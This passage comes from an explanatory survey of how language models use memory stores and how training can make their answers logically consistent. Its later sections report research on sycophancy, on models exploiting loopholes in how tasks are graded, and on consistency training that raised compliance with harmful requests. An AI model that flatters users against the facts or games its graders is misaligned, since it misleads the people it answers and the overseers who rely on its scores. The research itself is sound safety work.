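A correct entry also has to reach the model and affect its answer. Studies differ on where this usually fails. Of the 59 questions that Eywa got wrong on a 500-question test, 39 failed because the search missed the right fact or dropped it before it reached the model, and only one failed because the model did not use a fact it had been given. But in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61% to 62% of errors across three memory systems came after the system had found the relevant memory. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), failed searches were the largest category of errors, but the share of facts that were found but not used grew as the memory systems improved.

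The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because repeating a stored fact is easier than noticing that it matters. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that knows about a user's pollen allergy and still recommends a spring picnic in an open field. Some failures of this kind remained even when the prompt included the relevant preference, so neither the store nor the search caused them.

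The model may also have its own answer in its weights. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured what happens when a supplied passage conflicts with what a model already knows. They wrote passages with true and false answers to questions about news events, and varied the instructions. The *baseline* prompt told the model to use both sources and give the answer it believed. The *verify* prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from the passage or decline. These are the results for events that the models could have learned about in training:

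| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, verify | Correct with a true passage, baseline | Correct with a true passage, verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

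Telling the models to check the passage made them accept more false passages and reject more true ones. The instruction to answer from the passage, rather than the checking, seems to have caused this. In a separate comparison on recent events, giving the passage priority without any check made the models adopt false answers more often, and adding the check made them do so less often.

A different prompt warned the models that passages might mislead and told them to trust their own knowledge first. It restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the verify prompt had displaced, with almost no effect on accuracy with true passages. It may still be the wrong prompt for a belief store, because people keep a store largely to record what has changed since the model's training. If Ana was married when the model learned about her and the store records her divorce, a model that trusts its own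 knowledge first will get her marital status wrong. The events in this part of the test were over before training ended, so the results give little evidence about how the prompt affects true entries that contradict something the model once learned correctly.

A language model can give an outdated answer even when its weights also encode the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines such cases in four open models, where the researchers could elicit both answers. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. A store that keeps valid times could supply such dates automatically.

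This interference is hard to detect by looking for the old fact in the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about real texts with questions about altered, fictitious versions. Familiarity with the original affected the models' performance, but when they failed on a reasoning question about an altered text, they gave the original answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Asking a model in advance what it knows isn't reliable either. In a pilot for *MemToC* (2026), a small Qwen model answered "unknown" to 104 of 107 questions, then answered some of them correctly after a tool returned a wrong result.

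Designers can avoid relying on the model to read exact values correctly. A delivery program can require a person_id from the model instead of an address, then fetch the address from the store. This prevents the model from getting the street wrong or using one from its training. The model can still supply the person_id of the wrong Ana Duarte, in which case the program will send the parcel to that person's address in Oslo.

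## Training consistency into a model's weights

A belief store helps only if the model reads and uses its contents. When a model answers from its weights alone, its answers will be consistent only if training made them so. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, because it scores each answer separately.

### Why separate scores can't express a rule

In supervised training, a developer supplies questions with target answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make each target more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the program makes high-reward answers more probable. Both methods maximise a sum with one term per question.

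Suppose nobody knows whether Ana and Tomas are married, but a developer wants a model to give matching answers to "Is Tomas Ana's spouse?" and "Is Ana Tomas's spouse?" Let s₁ be the score for an answer to the first question and s₂ the score for an answer to the second. Whatever the scores are,

[s₁(yes) + s₂(yes)] + [s₁(no) + s₂(no)] = [s₁(yes) + s₂(no)] + [s₁(no) + s₂(yes)].

The left side adds the scores of the two consistent pairs of answers, and the right side adds the scores of the two inconsistent pairs. Since the totals are equal, no choice of scores can rank both consistent pairs above both inconsistent pairs. A developer who knows the right answers can label both questions, but this teaches the model only two facts about one couple, and each new couple needs two more labels.

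Pres and colleagues accept that a model might become consistent anyway if its training data cover enough cases. They doubt that more data will solve the problem, because developers have nearly exhausted the text they can easily get and the inconsistencies remain. They propose a *consistency function* φ, which scores several questions and answers together. Training then tries to raise

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)],

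where the x's are questions, the y's are the model's answers, and E is the average over the answers it might give. For a yes-or-no rule, φ is 0 when the answers obey the rule and −1 when they break it. The rule itself pairs a relation between questions with a relation between answers. If one question reverses the other, the two answers about the marriage must match. If two prompts differ only in the user's opinion, the answers must match again. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer in either case.

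There are three ways to combine φ with the ordinary training score L(θ), where θ stands for the weights and a higher score is better:

| Form | What training does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Maximises L(θ), allowing only weights for which E[φ] = 0 |
| Penalty | Maximises L(θ) + λE[φ], where λ sets how much consistency matters |
| Posterior regularisation | Maximises L(θ) while keeping the model close to the nearest distribution of answers that obeys the rule |

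Only hard constraints resemble those in a database. Training adjusts weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score, and a pass-or-fail condition generally provides no such direction. Pres and colleagues therefore leave hard constraints until the model answers, when a program can discard rule-breaking answers without changing the weights.

### A penalty worked by hand

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is Tomas Ana's spouse?" with probability a = 0.8, and to "Is Ana Tomas's spouse?" with probability b = 0.3. If it answers the questions independently, the answers match with probability

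ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38.

The average of φ is therefore −0.62. A common alternative penalty is −ln 0.38 ≈ 0.97, which would be zero if the answers always matched. The table adds an accuracy term, −ln a, for a developer who knows that Tomas is Ana's spouse. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

| Model's answers | a | b | Chance of a match | Penalty | Accuracy term | Total |
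|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 1.19 |
| Affirms both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Denies both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.905 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 60% sure of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.16 |

The penalty is the same whether the model affirms or denies both that A is married to B and that B is married to A, so it could satisfy the rule for every couple by denying all marriages. The accuracy term rules this out. One label per couple is enough, because the penalty carries it over to the reversed question, even if the label is wrong.

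In the last row, believing both statements to degree 0.6 is coherent, but the model is still penalized because two independent answers drawn from that belief differ 48% of the time. The penalty falls only as the model becomes more certain, whether or not it has better evidence. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) use this penalty, known as the *semantic loss*, in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, and acknowledge that assuming independence can bias what a model learns.

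Posterior regularisation often amounts to sampling answers, keeping the consistent ones and training on those. Here 24% of the pairs are yes–yes and 14% are no–no. The program discards the other pairs, so 63% of those it keeps are yes–yes, and training moves both a and b towards 0.63. A second round moves them towards 0.75. The procedure doesn't check whether Ana and Tomas are married, so the result depends on where a and b start. If b had started at 0.1, only 31% of the consistent pairs would have been yes–yes, and further rounds would have taught the model to deny the marriage.

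### A proposal from database research

In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (2023), Mousavi and Termehchy proposed that developers repair models the way database managers repair inconsistent data. Their talk on the proposal illustrates how databases and models differ, using a table that lists two people who work at Meta, one at Google and one at Microsoft. When asked where John Doe works, a database returns "unknown", while a probabilistic model of the table might return Meta with a probability of 50%.

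Mousavi and Termehchy take their constraints from ontologies, which are collections of facts and rules about a subject, such as the rule that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. Simply adding the rules to the training text is a problem because long lists didn't fit into the inputs of most models at the time, and because a model may treat a rule as just more context. They suggest building rules into the model's internal representations instead, for instance by placing the region for "president" inside the region for "person". They also suggest extra training tasks in which the model predicts the type of a missing entity.

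For models that already exist, they distinguish two kinds of repair:

- *Fact-based repair* samples cases of a rule, queries the model about each one and edits the facts that break the rule. As in a database, many different sets of edits might restore consistency, so the program should look for a small one.
- *Constraint-based repair* changes the part of the model that represents the rule itself. If a model has learned an incomplete version of "marriage runs both ways", correcting it once might fix thousands of couples.

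The second idea depends on the hypothesis that such a part exists, which the paper doesn't test. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, which gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Researchers had already carried out parts of the proposal by editing single facts in models' weights and using solvers to correct models' answers. Earlier in 2023, *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* had also added the probability of violating integrity constraints to the training loss of a program that works out relations such as "Anne is the niece of Dorothy". Calanzone and colleagues later trained language models with a penalty for breaking declared rules. None of the training experiments described here involves finding and repairing the weights that represent a rule.

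### Training with declared rules

Calanzone and colleagues first trained a version of Macaw, the model used in BeliefBank. The training facts covered seven subjects, including albatrosses, computers and daffodils, and the test covered 85 others. They withheld facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, so the model had to infer them from the rules. A rule about K facts has up to 2ᴷ combinations of truth values, but a compiler turns each rule into a compact formula that a program can evaluate quickly.

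| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw, no further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macaw with ConCoRD's solver | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training on the same facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90% of the facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. It still scored 0.72 for consistency, which again shows how little that score means alone. When Calanzone and colleagues used 75% of all the facts, including conclusions, for ordinary training, the model reached 0.97 for accuracy and 0.98 for consistency, about the same as with the semantic loss and the same data. The semantic loss's main advantage was therefore that it needed fewer labelled facts.

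The gains extended to unseen facts, probably because many of the new subjects resembled those in training, as a sparrow resembles an albatross. But the general rules were the same in training and testing. Many of BeliefBank's labels were also derived from these rules, so a model that follows the rules tends to score higher.

A second experiment tested Llama 2 7B on a kind of rule left out of training. Implication consistency here is the share of rules with a true premise for which the model accepts the conclusion. Reversed implication is the corresponding measure for rules such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird". Negation consistency is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation.

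| Rules in training | Accuracy (F1) | Implication | Reversed implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| All together | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

Training on negation helped with reversed implications. Training on implications alone produced nearly perfect scores for implication and accuracy, but the model then gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Only training on all the rules produced good scores on every measure, though accuracy was lower than with implications alone. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the kinds of rule an application needs, or on all of them when in doubt.

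Consistency training raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by about a fifth on Wikipedia text. Calanzone and colleagues don't regard this increase as harmful to fluency. Ordinary training on the facts more than doubled perplexity.

In a further test, Llama 2 learned properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and then answered questions about 432 narrower ones. Accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72, but consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Another test used chains of scientific reasoning from a separate dataset. The model trained only on implications appeared to be 98% consistent, but in the version with yes-or-no answers it answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and never answered "no". Every statement in that test was true, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. The model trained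 on all the rules scored 69% on both the shortest and the longest chains, compared with 87% and 63% for the untrained model.

### Training on a model's own conclusions

A model can also supply the related statements itself. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write a claim, then statements that follow from it or contradict it. The model estimated the probability that each statement was true. A program then chose the most probable set of truth values that respected the implications and contradictions, and trained the model on the result.

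Suppose the claim is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", with an invented probability of 0.6. It implies "The UK is famous for country music" (0.3) and contradicts "Country music originated in the United States" (0.8). Three of the eight combinations show how the choice works:

| UK origin | UK famous for it | US origin | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | No |
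| **False** | **False** | **True** | **0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224** | **Yes** |
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 | Yes |

The program rejects the original claim, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5. BeliefBank's solver makes similar choices, but here the outcome changes the model's weights.

On a set of claims about people, places and things, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5% without human labels. The logic may have contributed only a small part of the gain, because training on the model's own claims without related statements reached 80.0%, and the margins of error overlap. Adding the related statements without checking their consistency gave 77.5%.

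Akyürek and colleagues also tested 250 pairs of similar statements, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland", where one is true and the other false. They report how often the model affirmed both and how often it got both right. Together with its accuracy, those figures determine the other two rows:

| Model's answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed both | 34.4% | 19.2% |
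| Denied both | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Got both right | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| Got both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |

The model contradicted itself less and was right more often, but it also denied both statements more often. Denying both isn't a contradiction, because someone could have been raised in neither place. But one of the statements was true, so denying both was still a mistake, and a measure that counted only contradictions would miss it.

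The method also improved the model's grasp of some consequences of new facts. After learning ten new facts, the model correctly answered 42% of questions that combined them with other knowledge, compared with 1% after ordinary training and 11% after editing with MEMIT. With 1,000 new facts, the best version of the method reached 15%.

On reversed questions about celebrities and their parents, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For facts linking people to descriptions, reversed accuracy reached only 11% to 16%. The model was prompted for implications in general, so it may have written out some of the reversed facts and then been trained on them. If so, it learned more sentences rather than the rule connecting parents and children. The method also covered only the direct implications of each claim.

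Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy under two conditions. The model's starting answers must be right with at least some probability p\*, and, given a right one, the average probability of a correct answer to a related question must rise from p to at least p/p\*. If p\* is 0.8 and p is 0.5, the probability must rise to 0.625. If p\* is 0.4 and p is still 0.5, it would have to rise to 1.25, which is impossible, so the method may not correct a model that is usually wrong about a subject.

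### Training against user pressure

The third approach teaches a model to ignore parts of a prompt that shouldn't affect its answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. It pairs ordinary multiple-choice questions with versions in which the user favours a wrong option.

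One study compared two methods. In *bias-augmented consistency training*, the model answers the plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the prompt includes the user's opinion. *Activation consistency training* instead reduces the squared distance between the model's internal states for the two prompts, but only over the text they share at the end.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching internal states would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the prompt with the user's opinion and copied in its internal states from the plain prompt. The model then resisted the user's suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without any copying and 65% when they copied only one layer.

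The training questions came from three sets of science and reasoning problems, and the test questions came from MMLU. Both methods reduced sycophancy on these unseen questions in Gemma models of several sizes and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the test used the same kind of pressure as the training, with a user suggesting an answer. Bias-augmented training didn't lower accuracy on the plain questions and slightly raised it for the two largest Gemma models. Training on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results in almost every comparison, probably because that model was weaker.

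Neither method supplies new knowledge. If a model answers the plain question wrongly, training makes it repeat the mistake when a user suggests a different answer, even if that answer is right.

### When the training makes a fault worse

That problem is worse when the plain answer already contains the fault the training is meant to remove. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 models to each have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

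The table gives the average change in how often the fault appeared for Irpan and colleagues' two methods, and the share of runs in which a fault became rarer.

| Fault | Activation training | Bias-augmented training | Runs with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded | −55.2 points | −48.5 points | 63% |
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training on bad advice | −17.2 points | −17.5 points | 72% |
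| Relying on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | +9.5 points | −13.2 points | 50% |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while attempts to exploit the grading took many forms. The cause is still uncertain. Sycophancy hardly changed when models were trained on their single most probable answers, without selection or revision, which suggests that these steps contributed to the increase in sycophancy under some of the other methods.

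These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good answers to the plain questions. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to copy were often sycophantic too. The starting point also mattered within the Llama 3.1 family. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the models Meta had further trained to follow instructions.

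Africa and Mani attribute this protection to training on human preferences. But Meta's instruction models have also had supervised training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines successive versions of three open models and finds that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised training. If that holds more widely, a developer who applies consistency training before the final stages may reinforce existing sycophancy.

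Consistency training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a test scored from 0 to 1, their average compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behaviour afterwards. They created the faults artificially and relied partly on language models to judge the answers, so the size of the effects may differ in ordinary models.

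### Fewer violations or none

A database that declares the marriage rule rejects every change that would break it, including changes about couples nobody thought of when writing the rule. Training a model lowers its rate of violations on questions like the ones it was trained on. In the best result above, a consistency of 0.99, the model still broke one in a hundred of the rules whose premise it accepted.

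Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of remaining violations but can't show that it is zero. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests reveal no violations, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A million similar cases could still include up to about 1,000 violations, and the limit doesn't apply to other kinds of question. Further training would also make the result out of date, because nothing rechecks the rule when the weights change.

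An external solver can guarantee that the answers it considers together are consistent but, as Calanzone and colleagues point out, not that they agree with answers from a separate call. To guarantee that too, the system would have to keep the earlier answers and check new ones against them.
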